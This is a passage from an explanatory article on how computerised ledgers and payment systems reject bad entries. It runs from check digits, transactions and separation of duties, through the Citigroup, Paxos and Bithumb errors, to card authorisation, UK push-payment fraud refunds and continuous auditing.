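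This is a good reason to keep auditors away from approvals, but someone else in the department can check payments in advance, although a colleague may be easier to pressure than an outsider. The other objections were that checking each voucher delayed payments, possibly to people who had done nothing wrong, and that the clerks who did it had to be paid. (An experiment in Pakistani public procurement later tested what such approvals cost.) Even after 1950, officials were looking for ways to check less. A White House file now in the Ford Library (1975) puts the savings from checking only a sample of small vouchers at more than $1.5 million a year.

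Computers greatly weakened the objections about time and money but barely weakened the one about responsibility, since an official can blame a program's approval as easily as an auditor's. The idea of checking first was already old, but before computers, a check that took seconds could cover only one thing, such as the notches on a stick or the number on a dial. A clerk had to read the papers to find out whether a bill was lawful, correctly added up and not already paid. A computer can do much of that reading for every payment before the money leaves.

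## How did computers make a ledger refuse a bad entry?

Programmers added the checks over several decades. The earliest tested a whole batch of entries together. Later ones tested each entry on its own, compared it with other records, and applied rules to the ledger as a whole. Someone had to write the rule for each check, and some enormous errors have got through because nobody had written a rule to catch them.

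### Totals and check digits

In the 1950s, a company that kept its accounts by machine usually collected invoices into batches. A clerk added up the amounts in each batch and wrote the total on a slip. Operators then punched one card per invoice, and a machine added up the cards. If a batch held invoices for $450, $1,200 and $10,000, the slip showed $11,650. If an operator punched $540 instead of $450, the cards added up to $11,740, and a supervisor held the batch back until someone found the mistake. Like a trial balance, the total showed that there was a mistake but not where it was. Unlike a trial balance, it was checked before the entries reached the ledger.

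Clerks often added up the supplier numbers too. The sum means nothing, but it changes if an operator punches one of the numbers wrong. Neither total catches an invoice that is in the stack twice, because the clerk and the machine both count both copies.

Staff could also recover easily from a bad run. The computer read the old master file and the day's cards and wrote a new master file, leaving the old one untouched (Gray, 1981, *The Transaction Concept*). If the result was wrong, staff could correct the cards and start again from the old file.

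With a check digit, a single number can be tested without consulting any other record. Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, received a patent in 1960 for a device that did this, and payment card numbers still use his formula. The calculation for 7992739871 begins by doubling every second digit, starting with the last one and working left. Any two-digit result is replaced by the sum of its digits, so 16 becomes 7.

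| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | | 18 | | 4 | | 6 | | 16 | | 2 |
| Value to add | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The values add up to 67. The check digit brings the total to the next multiple of ten, so here it is 3, and the full number is 79927398713.

The formula catches every error in a single digit, because doubling turns the ten digits into ten different values. It also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits, but it misses 09 typed as 90, since 0 and 9 keep the same value when doubled, and it misses 22 typed as 55, 33 as 66, and 44 as 77 (or the reverse). Swapping two digits that are two places apart never changes the total, so 79937298713 also passes. A correctly typed number that belongs to the wrong supplier will pass too. So will one in ten numbers typed at random.

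### Comparing the entry with other records

Once clerks typed entries at terminals, a program could reject a mistake while the clerk still had the invoice at hand. A field test checks that the amount is a number, that the date exists, and that the supplier is on the company's list. A range test checks that the amount lies between two limits. With an upper limit of $50,000, it stops a $10,000 invoice typed as $100,000, but not one typed as $1,000 or $19,000. Lowering the upper limit would catch more typing errors but also block more genuine large invoices. Tests for duplicates involve the same trade-off, as the searches in Richmond showed.

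Refusals were common. Gray wrote that even in a very carefully managed system, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error.

Before the company pays an invoice, three-way matching compares it with the purchase order, which records the quantity and price, and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the supplier bills for 100 chairs when the office ordered and received 10, the program blocks the payment.

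Companies usually allow a small difference, perhaps 2%, because otherwise rounding and delivery charges would delay many good invoices. A supplier who knows this can overcharge by 1% every time. The match also depends on an accurate receipt. If a warehouse clerk signs for chairs that never came, a false invoice will match, and at McKesson & Robbins the fraudsters forged sets of papers that agreed with each other.

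### Gray's transaction

Disks made ledgers faster to update but easier to damage. A program could now overwrite one balance instead of copying the whole file, but this erased the old figure. A transfer required two such changes, so if the computer failed between them, the money could leave one account without reaching the other.

Gray, who worked at the computer maker Tandem, described a transaction as a group of changes with three properties. It is atomic, meaning that either all the changes happen or none do. It is durable, meaning that its effects survive later failures. It is also consistent, meaning that it obeys the rules the system's designers have set for the data. He traced the idea to contract law and compared it to a wedding, in which the minister pronounces the couple married only after both have agreed.

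One way to make transactions atomic is to keep a log, where the program records each balance before changing it. Suppose Ann has $300, Ben has $50, and their bank doesn't allow balances below zero. Ann tries to send Ben $500.

| Step | Ann | Ben | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300 | $50 | Empty |
| Add $500 to Ben's account | $300 | $550 | Ben had $50 |
| Take $500 from Ann's account | −$200 | $550 | Ben had $50, Ann had $300 |
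| Test the rule: Ann's balance is below zero | −$200 | $550 | No change |
| Roll back, using the log | $300 | $50 | Both changes undone |

A real program would probably check Ann's balance first, but the result would be the same. The two balances add up to $350 both at the start and after both changes, so a rule that money must not appear or disappear would have allowed the overdraft. The transfer fails only because the bank has a separate rule against overdrafts.

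Until the transaction ends, the system has to stop Ben from spending the $550, usually by locking the account. Otherwise Ben could pay the money to a third person, and undoing Ann's transfer would mean undoing that payment as well, which might already be final.

The same log protects against a power cut. When the computer restarts, it reverses the changes made by any transaction that has no commit record, the log entry that makes a transaction final. Gray pointed out that this means refusing a bad entry takes very little extra work. A system that can undo half-finished work after a crash can also undo it when the data looks bad. A programmer in 1981 could back out of a half-entered transaction with a single command, which had meant more work for a clerk in 1930.

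After a transaction commits, the only way to correct it is with a second transaction that compensates for it. Bookkeepers had long corrected errors the same way, by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A rollback can restore a number in a database, but it can't put banknotes back into a cash machine. Gray called actions like dispensing cash "real" actions. He gave the example of Theseus, who could follow his string back out of the labyrinth but couldn't bring the Minotaur back to life.

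Gray solved this by leaving real actions until last. The program first does everything it can reverse, and adds the cash withdrawal to a list of actions to do later. It hands out the cash only after the transaction has committed. If the system crashes at that point, it may go through the list again, so each action has a number that lets the system discard duplicates.

This doesn't work when several organisations each have to make a final decision. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer sees a single transaction, but each company considers its own booking complete. If the customer cancels, the agent has to cancel with each company, and by then a full hotel may have turned other people away. Gray proposed that the system keep a list of the cancellations needed. If one of them failed, the program might just send a person the message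 "Help, I can't handle this". These cancellations are compensating transactions, as are ACH reversals, which can also fail.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

Gray's consistency rules protect a ledger only if every program that changes it obeys them. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, from the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described what a company needed to ensure this. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records.

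Under this model, nobody can open the ledger and change a balance directly. A clerk can only run procedures that someone has certified as turning valid data into other valid data. The clerk's input is untrusted, and one of these procedures must accept or reject it. Other procedures check that the data is valid, for example that the accounts balance. The system also keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, and a log detailed enough to reconstruct what each procedure did. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

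Much of the way computers refuse a bad entry comes from double-entry bookkeeping, which doesn't let a bookkeeper change one account alone. Clark and Wilson called a restricted change of this kind a well-formed transaction. Their procedures for verifying the data do roughly what a trial balance does, but can run far more often.

Computerized ledgers also inherited the main weakness of double entry. If the ledger lists 100 chairs and the office has 10, every entry may still be well formed, because a program can't check what is in the office. Clark and Wilson proposed separation of duties to address this. But people can collude, so somebody still has to count the chairs from time to time.

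In 1990 the security consultants Nash and Poland argued in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that Clark and Wilson's original model was too rigid. The model separated duties by giving each user a fixed set of procedures, so that clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. In real offices, a supervisor sometimes verifies a complicated invoice, and a purchasing officer with spare time helps with the typing. This is acceptable as long as no one handles the same invoice twice. Nash and Poland therefore proposed that the system record on each invoice who has worked on it, and refuse anyone who tries to perform a second step.

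Even this rule can be too strict. If the only supervisor in the office at lunchtime has already verified an invoice, nobody can authorise payment, and Nash and Poland expected staff to get round this by borrowing passwords. They suggested letting an officer repeat the verification and take over responsibility for it, so that the supervisor could authorise the payment. Clark and Wilson had accepted the need for more flexible separation in a later draft, so this criticism did more to improve the model than to refute it.

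Nash and Poland's second objection concerned the RGL250, a hand-held device that produced a code proving that a payment instruction was genuine. Two officers from different teams had to approve each instruction or batch, but the clerk who typed it in never had to log in. This broke some of Clark and Wilson's rules, yet several thousand of the devices were in use and companies' auditors accepted them. The clerk's identity mattered less because the officers were responsible for checking what the clerk had typed. The auditors' approval is weak evidence that the device prevented losses, but the example shows that a company can reasonably put its strictest check at authorisation instead of at every step, though it then depends heavily on the officers reading what they approve.

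### Citigroup: $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), the trouble started in mid-March, when a check for possible sanctions violations wrongly blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee should have deleted the zeros but didn't.

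A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the mistake. Citigroup therefore had separation of duties, but evidently no working limit on the amount someone could post from that screen. About 90 minutes after the posting, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the entry several hours later, and no money had left the bank.

Citigroup told Fortune magazine that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). This is plausible, because the mistaken entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and a real payment would have had to pass further checks. But those checks haven't always stopped smaller errors. In 2020 Citigroup sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead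 of a $7.8 million interest payment, which led to a two-year legal battle. The bank also made a large input error in share trading in 2022. Internal figures published by The Irish Times show ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In these cases the bank processed a wrong amount but was able to recover it.

### Paxos: $300 trillion in new tokens

Paxos issues PayPal's stablecoin, PYUSD, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value of one dollar. On 15 October 2025 Paxos created 300 trillion of these tokens by mistake. DL News' *Paxos’ $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm’s trust charter bid* reconstructs the sequence from the public blockchain. Paxos destroyed 300 million tokens, created 300 trillion, destroyed those, and then created 300 million, which was probably the amount it had meant to create in the first place.

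The two amounts differ by a factor of exactly one million. Wharton's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* explains that the PYUSD program counts in millionths of a token, so it stores 300 million tokens as 300 trillion units. A person or program may have converted the number twice. Paxos called the incident an internal technical error.

The blockchain accepted the instruction because it came from the right key. In CryptoSlate's *The day $300 trillion appeared and then vanished on Ethereum*, the security firm Quill Audits found that a single key could create tokens with no limit on the amount or rate and no second approval. The program also did not compare the new tokens with the dollars that Paxos held to back them. By contrast, Circle, which runs a larger stablecoin, caps the total that each authorised address can create, as a researcher pointed out in Protos' *Paxos’ 300 trillion fat finger raises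 concerns over PYUSD integrity*.

Paxos said it identified the error immediately, though it took 22 minutes to destroy the tokens. The tokens had never left its own wallets, so it recovered all of them. Aave, a lending service that accepted PYUSD, temporarily froze the token as a precaution. The error was also easy to notice because the amount was several times larger than all the dollars in the world. If Paxos had created 330 million tokens instead of 300 million, the error might have lasted much longer.

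### Bithumb: bitcoins that didn't exist

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, planned to give away about 620,000 won (roughly $425) in a promotion on 6 February 2026, but an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. The exchange credited 249 customers with a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

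Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins. The Bitcoin network would have rejected any transfer of coins that Bithumb didn't have, but these credits were entries in the exchange's own ledger, which had no such rule. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) covers the parliamentary inquiry that followed, where Bithumb's chief executive said that the exchange used to require several approvals for a payout but had left this step out during a system upgrade. It had also failed to set up a separate account to limit what a promotion could pay out. The chief executive agreed that the same mistake could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins, roughly half of all that exist.

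Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual holdings only once a day. But the company says it detected the error within 20 minutes and froze the accounts within 40, according to The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging*. By then some recipients had sold bitcoins to other customers, and the price on the exchange had briefly fallen by up to 18%.

These sales made the mistake much harder to undo than Citigroup's or Paxos's. Bithumb could delete a credit that was still in a customer's account, but if the customer had sold it, the buyer had paid real money. Bithumb got nearly all the bitcoins back, but on 9 February it was still missing 125, worth about 13 billion won (around $9 million), according to Digital Today. Financial News gives the same value for 1,788 missing bitcoins, which can't be right at the price of the time. The recipients may have sold 1,788. Bithumb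 covered the gap from its own assets and, as Lee reports, paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation to customers hurt by the price swings.

In March, Bithumb sued four customers who had refused to return what they received. By early November it had won three of the cases at first instance (홍, 2026, *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*, ZDNet Korea). The fourth and largest, for about 500 million won, was still undecided nine months after the mistake.

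South Korea's financial regulator then inspected the five largest exchanges and found that three of them compared their ledgers with their holdings only every 24 hours, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The regulator decided to require a comparison every five minutes, with an automatic halt to trading if the gap is large. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the head of the country's Financial Supervisory Service had already called even five minutes "very long". A customer can sell bitcoins in less time than that.

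Exchanges must also have a program that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the original plan, and a third party must cross-check what the employee enters. The program would have stopped Bithumb's payout if someone had recorded the plan in won. If the same employee mistakenly enters both the plan and the payout in bitcoin, the two will match and the program won't block the payout.

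## How is a card or bank payment approved or refused in seconds?

A shop's terminal or a customer's banking app sends a short message to the bank that holds the account, and a computer there runs tests and replies. For a card, approval only reserves the money, and the customer can still dispute the payment months later. A bank transfer can be final within seconds, so money is much harder to recover when the tests miss a problem.

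### Printed lists and floor limits

In 1968, a shop that took BankAmericard, later renamed Visa, could accept a small purchase without asking anyone. Each shop had a floor limit, typically $50, or $100 for customers with a star on their card. For anything above that limit, a clerk had to telephone the shop's bank. An operator looked for the card number on a printed list of stolen cards, found the customer's account in a binder, and read through a handwritten list of purchases approved since the binder was printed. If another bank had issued the card, the operator put the shop on hold and called that bank, where someone made the same checks.

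Estimates from the time put the average wait at five to twenty minutes. Many shopkeepers avoided calling. Some asked for cash or a cheque instead, some judged customers by their appearance, and others copied an approval code from an earlier sale.

For a purchase below the floor limit, the shop only had to check the card number against a list of bad cards. In the 1970s the card companies mailed a "hot list" the size of a telephone book every week, according to The Green Sheet (2017), a trade magazine. A clerk who didn't find the card there wrote a page number from the list on the sales slip (The Green Sheet, 2023), presumably to prove that they had looked.

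These lists were always out of date. Someone who stole a new card from a mailbox could use it for a week or more before the issuing bank saw the first sales slip. Thieves also worked out the floor limits and stayed below them. The banks tolerated some of this fraud because a telephone call about a small purchase cost more than they earned from it. The card's issuer bore the loss if the shop had followed the rules, so shops had little reason to do more.

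### BankAmericard's network

The first computer systems made decisions for the customers of one bank or group of banks. At National Data Corporation in Atlanta, operators typed in the details of a purchase and a computer decided whether to approve it, which cut the average wait to 22 seconds. Most client banks had the computer check only whether the card number was in a file of bad accounts. Some also had it track how much each customer could still spend. A rival system in the Midwest never refused a purchase automatically. If its computer couldn't approve a purchase, it passed the call to a person, possibly because a mistaken refusal would embarrass an honest customer.

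These systems still required a second telephone call if the card came from a bank outside the group. According to *Automating Authorization*, BankAmericard addressed this with a network called BASE, which went into production in April 1973. An operator at the shop's bank typed in the request, and a central computer in California read the first digits of the card number and forwarded the request to the issuer. At most issuers a bell then rang on a terminal, and an employee looked up the account and typed a reply. If nobody replied in time, BASE could approve or refuse the purchase under rules the issuer had set.

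Before BASE, an approval between two banks took four to five minutes. BASE cut that to 56 seconds, or about a minute and a half if the issuer's computer wasn't connected. Shops could also now get approvals at night.

BASE didn't change the wait when the shop and the customer used the same bank. Floor limits stayed, so most purchases still went through without approval. The limits disappeared completely only after terminals became cheap enough for ordinary shops to send every purchase to the issuer.

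### One card payment today

Suppose someone taps a card to buy an $80 pair of shoes. The terminal sends a message containing the card number, the amount, the shop's identity and a code that the card's chip calculates for this purchase alone. The message goes to the shop's bank, then to the card network, and then to the bank that issued the card.

The issuer's computer checks whether the account exists, whether the card has expired, whether anyone has reported it stolen, and whether the chip's code is genuine. It compares the $80 with the customer's balance or remaining credit. Another program estimates the probability that the purchase is fraudulent. The issuer then sends back an approval code or a refusal, usually within a second or two.

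The issuer has set aside $80 of the customer's limit, but no money has moved yet. Settlement may follow three to five days later, according to *Terms to Know*, a glossary from the payment company Apriva. The shop first sends its approved sales to its bank for clearing, often in one batch at the end of the day. The final amount can differ from the approved one, for example when a restaurant adds a tip.

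The customer can dispute the payment even after settlement, usually for about four months. If the shoes never arrive, or a thief bought them, the issuer can return the money to the customer through a chargeback, which reclaims it from the shop's bank, and the bank takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a signed delivery receipt. A chargeback can take account of facts nobody knew when the issuer approved the purchase, but a dishonest customer can also use one to avoid paying for shoes that did arrive.

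The issuer usually bears the cost of a fraudulent payment it approved in a shop, but for online purchases the shop usually bears it unless the issuer has confirmed the customer's identity. Online shops therefore often run their own fraud checks before contacting the issuer.

### Scoring each purchase

A stolen card with plenty of credit left passes the balance test. Issuers first wrote rules to catch unusual spending, such as refusing a third purchase of electronics within an hour. In the early 1990s they began using neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

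To train one, an issuer gives it many past purchases, each labelled as genuine or fraudulent. The data might include the amount, the type of shop, and the time and distance since the customer's last purchase. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, combines the results over several layers, and produces a score. If the score is too low for a fraud or too high for a genuine purchase, the training program changes the weights slightly. After many changes, the network gives high scores to combinations of details that have often turned out to be fraud. The $80 shoes might get a low score in the customer's home town, but a high one if the same card had paid for petrol 2,000 miles away twenty minutes earlier.

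The issuer refuses purchases that score above a threshold, which it sets by weighing the cost of approving fraud against the cost of refusing honest customers. Because fraud is rare, an issuer with a good test can still refuse many more honest customers than thieves. In 2024 about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made with European cards were fraudulent, or roughly one in 6,500, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the ECB.

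Suppose a test flags 80% of frauds and only 0.1% of genuine payments. A million payments would include about 154 frauds. The test would flag 123 of them and about 1,000 genuine payments, so eight out of nine refusals would be mistakes. The real share of mistakes should be somewhat lower, because the European figure includes only frauds that got past the existing checks.

The EBA and ECB figures cover payments that went through, so they can't show how many genuine payments banks refused. Banks would find these refusals hard to count, because a customer whose genuine purchase is refused may pay with another card and never complain. Companies that sell anti-fraud software publish estimates of false refusals, but they have an interest in making the problem look large.

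### Chips and online fraud

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip calculates a new code for each purchase from a secret key that is very hard to extract, which makes copied data much less useful in a shop. But the chip doesn't help when a customer types a card number into a website. For these sales, Visa's *Card Acceptance Guidelines* list other checks, including the customer's address, the security code printed on the card, and a service called Verified by Visa.

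European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer has to prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. For remote payments, the resulting code works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

Most card fraud now happens in remote payments, which are mainly online. Remote payments made up about 28% of European card spending in 2024 but 83% of the value of card fraud. Fraud accounted for 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.007% of the value of face-to-face ones. Across all card payments, the rate was 0.033%, or 33 cents per €1,000.

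Strong authentication probably reduces fraud. The fraud rate was about 17 times higher for card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required, than for domestic ones. Some of that gap may have other causes, since payments abroad probably include more online purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

### When the money moves between banks

Banks settle transfers with each other in one of two main ways. Suppose that in one day Bank A's customers send $100 million to customers of Bank B, Bank B's customers send $90 million to customers of Bank C, and Bank C's customers send $70 million to customers of Bank A. Under end-of-day net settlement, the banks pay only the differences. Bank A pays $30 million, Bank B receives $10 million and Bank C receives $20 million. This needs much less cash than moving the full $260 million. But if Bank A fails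 in the afternoon, Bank B may already have let its customers spend money that it will never receive.

Under real-time gross settlement, each payment settles separately and in full as soon as it goes through, so Bank B has the $100 million before it credits anyone. But Bank A needs the whole $100 million, or credit from the central bank, when it pays.

Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments, can check whether a bank has enough money for a payment before it goes through. Suppose a bank has $40 million in its account at the Federal Reserve and may overdraw it by $25 million during the day. If the bank tries to send $70 million, Fedwire can reject the payment or hold it until the Federal Reserve has reviewed it. The Federal Reserve applies this real-time control mainly to banks it considers risky. For others, it reviews overdrafts afterwards and contacts a bank that has exceeded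 its limit. The control tests only whether the bank can afford the payment, so a mistake like Citigroup's payment to Revlon's lenders would pass if the account held enough.

Instant payments for ordinary customers can use either kind of settlement. FedNow settles each payment individually. Britain's Faster Payments system usually credits the recipient within seconds, and the banks settle the net amounts with each other later. Customers notice little difference, because in both cases the recipient can spend the money almost at once.

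### When the customer authorises the fraud

A woman gets a call from someone claiming to be from her bank's fraud department. The caller says that thieves are emptying her account and tells her to move £8,000 to a "safe" one. She logs in with her own password, on her own phone, and confirms the payment. The balance is sufficient, the receiving account exists, and she authorised the transfer. The payment is valid but wrong, because it sends a criminal the money she was trying to protect.

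In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud, and it cost UK consumers £460 million in 2023. In Europe, according to the EBA and ECB, such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Transfers that had passed strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks apply it to riskier payments. Strong authentication also does little to prevent fraud in which the real customer confirms the payment.

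Transfer fraud is rarer than card fraud, at about 0.001% of the value sent, but customers bore about 85% of transfer fraud losses in 2024, compared with 38% of card fraud losses.

Speed makes this worse, because a victim who becomes suspicious an hour later may still be able to stop a transfer that is waiting for an evening batch, but not an instant one. But the European figures on instant payments are mixed. From 2022 to 2024, the number of instant transfers roughly doubled, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. By value, fraud rose by 59% and instant payments as a whole by 74%. The average fraudulent instant transfer in late 2024 was €1,332, compared with €3,012 for an ordinary transfer, probably in part because companies made fewer instant payments.

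### Checking the payee's name

Banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the customer had typed, even if the name was wrong. In the UK, a service called Confirmation of Payee now compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If the names differ, the customer sees a warning but can usually still pay.

This should catch many typing errors and invoices on which a criminal has replaced the supplier's account number. It is less useful against the caller in the example, who can tell the victim which name to enter or invent a reason to ignore the warning.

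The largest UK banking groups introduced the service from 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of transactions. Later extensions raised this to around 99% of Faster Payments. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for missing its deadline, as PSR's *Fraud victims get £243 million back* reports. UK consumers still lost £485 million to authorised fraud in 2022, when most payments already had the check, though losses might have been higher without it.

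Most payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since 9 October 2025. The latest European fraud figures stop at the end of 2024, so they can't show whether the check has worked.

### Making banks refund the victims

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half, so it has a reason to look for criminals among its own account holders, which the victim's bank can't do. A firm can deduct up to £100 from a refund, and can refuse one if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, but these exceptions don't apply to customers it considers vulnerable.

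Some firms had already been refunding customers under a voluntary code. In 2023, these firms refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding the bank TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, compared the new rule's first year with April to December 2023. The value of scams fell by 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year, and the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Firms had also tightened their checks, for example by monitoring incoming payments more closely and having specialist staff talk to customers who seemed to be under a fraudster's influence.

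The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and relied partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve at all. This fits the idea that firms with the most to lose tried hardest. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, and those with low rates had less room to improve. Interviews support a real effect, since one firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

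When it announced the results, the PSR attributed the fall in scams to the policy. Frontier Economics was more cautious, calling the policy a key driver but saying it couldn't be definitive about how large the effect was.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported a less favourable result than the evaluation, with authorised fraud rising by 19% in 2025. It dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation uses the date the victim paid. Victims of fake investments may take a year or more to realise they were scammed, so many 2025 claims probably concern payments made before the rule began. The evaluation included only losses reported within six months, which makes the two periods comparable but misses many investment and romance scams. The two datasets broadly agree when both use claim dates and exclude investment scams. The fall in quickly discovered scams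 is therefore fairly well established, but nobody yet knows whether scams that take longer to discover also fell.

Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Reported losses from scams involving international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, although they had been rising since well before the rule began. If the whole £39 million increase in international losses came from displaced fraud, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million improvement.

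Frontier Economics estimates the policies cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This assumes the policies caused the entire fall. If they caused only two-thirds of it, the benefit before costs would be about £49 million, roughly equal to the extra cost. The consultants consider their estimate conservative because they think fraud would otherwise have grown.

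There is little sign so far that customers have become careless because they expect a refund, which was one worry about the rule. Over the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to PSR (2026), although some firms say a lack of care is hard to prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so it can't yet have changed many people's behaviour.

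Firms refunded 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. This is higher than the evaluation's 65% because it excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rules. Firms funded most of the refunds themselves, since victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims. Up to June 2025, only 67% of receiving firms paid the victim's bank their half of the refund within the five-day limit, according to PSR's *Practical insights for consumers and firms*.

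### Holding a suspicious payment

UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been allowed to delay some suspicious payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that a bank can do this only if, by the end of that next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs more time to question the customer or a relevant third party.

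The bank can use this time to tell the woman in the example that it never asks customers to move money to a "safe account". It does not have to delay the payment, according to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under the FCA's final guidance (2024), a delay can last no more than four business days, and the bank may have to cover any costs the delay causes the customer.

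Nobody has measured how much fraud these delays prevent. There is also little evidence of how much they harm honest customers. One firm reported holding more payments after the refund rule began, but later resolving them faster and stopping fewer genuine ones. The ombudsman, who handles complaints against banks, received relatively few about delays. Businesses may suffer more, because a held payment can stop them from paying their staff on time.

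Frontier Economics' technical report includes one measurement of how much an extra check can reduce completed payments. A company that handles payments from bank accounts to shops reported that one bank had begun asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop this way. The share of customers who completed their payments fell by about 10 percentage points. Some of those who didn't may have been avoiding a scam, but most were probably trying to buy something.

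## What did continuous auditing add?

Continuous auditing repeats an auditor's tests every day or so, which lets a company find a bad transaction within days instead of months. It usually can't stop the transaction, but it can examine many transactions together and find problems that a check on a single payment would miss.

*Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, distinguishes the two activities by who carries them out. In continuous auditing, a company's internal auditors run automated tests of its risks and controls. In continuous monitoring, managers run similar tests to check their own controls. The nightly search for duplicate invoices in the opening example would be auditing if the auditors ran it and monitoring if the accounts department did. In both cases, someone reads a list the next morning, too late to refuse an entry, which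 validation can do.

### AT&T's audit workstation

In the late 1980s, a survey of internal auditors identified AT&T's large computer systems as a potentially very large exposure. In response, Miklos Vasarhelyi, Fern Halper and their colleagues built the Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS) and tried a prototype on two of the company's financial systems. *The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how it worked.

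The financial systems already produced regular reports for managers. CPAS had them send an extra copy of each report to a separate workstation, where a program picked out the important figures and stored them in a database. The instruction to send the copies was the only change to the system under audit. The workstation displayed that system as a flowchart, which let an auditor move from an overview to the figures for one part.

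Some tests compared a single figure, such as the number of bills held back because of serious errors, with a standard. Others checked whether several figures were consistent. For billing, the dollars billed should equal the charges received, minus those that failed the system's checks, plus or minus any change in the charges held over.

Suppose charges of $1,000,000 arrive on Tuesday. Charges worth $30,000 fail the checks, and the amount held over rises from $200,000 to $250,000. The company should bill $1,000,000 − $30,000 − $50,000 = $920,000, but the evening report shows $880,000. If the auditors set the alarm to go off at a gap of 1%, or $9,200, the missing $40,000 triggers it. The system may have skipped a file, in which case the company can send the remaining bills on Wednesday instead of a year later, when the money would be much harder to collect.

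The test misses a charge that arrived with the wrong price, because the wrong price is on both sides of the equation.

Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. The lowest level reported faults in the audit system itself, the second went to operating managers, the third called in an auditor, and the highest warned the auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

It was harder to decide when an alarm should go off. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a fictitious long-distance telephone business that receives call records on tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset of 130,000 calls. A call costs $0.71, and 47% of customers get a 25% discount, so 100 tapes should produce about $3.54 million in bills. But if the number of tapes per dataset normally varies between 1.8 and 2.8, 100 tapes could produce anything from $2.9 million to $4.5 million. An alarm that goes off only outside that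 range could miss a loss of $500,000. Calculating a separate ratio for each type of supplier would narrow the range, but someone has to know that the types differ.

### Putting the auditor's program inside the ledger

A daily report gives only totals. To see every transaction, an auditor can put a program inside the accounting system. Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy described this approach for databases in 1989 and called the program an "embedded audit module". The module examines each transaction as the system processes it and can copy suspicious ones to a file for the auditor.

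The people who run a ledger have good reason to dislike this. If the computer handles records one at a time, a module that adds a tenth of a second to each of a million records adds almost 28 hours, which is too long for a nightly run. A fault in the module could also stop the company from sending bills. Vasarhelyi warned that such modules could slow down a large system, and advised installing them only when the company was already changing the system.

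Vasarhelyi also suggested a compromise in which the auditor copies the database's crash-recovery log to another computer and tests the individual transactions there. This doesn't slow the ledger much, but the tests run after the ledger has accepted the entries.

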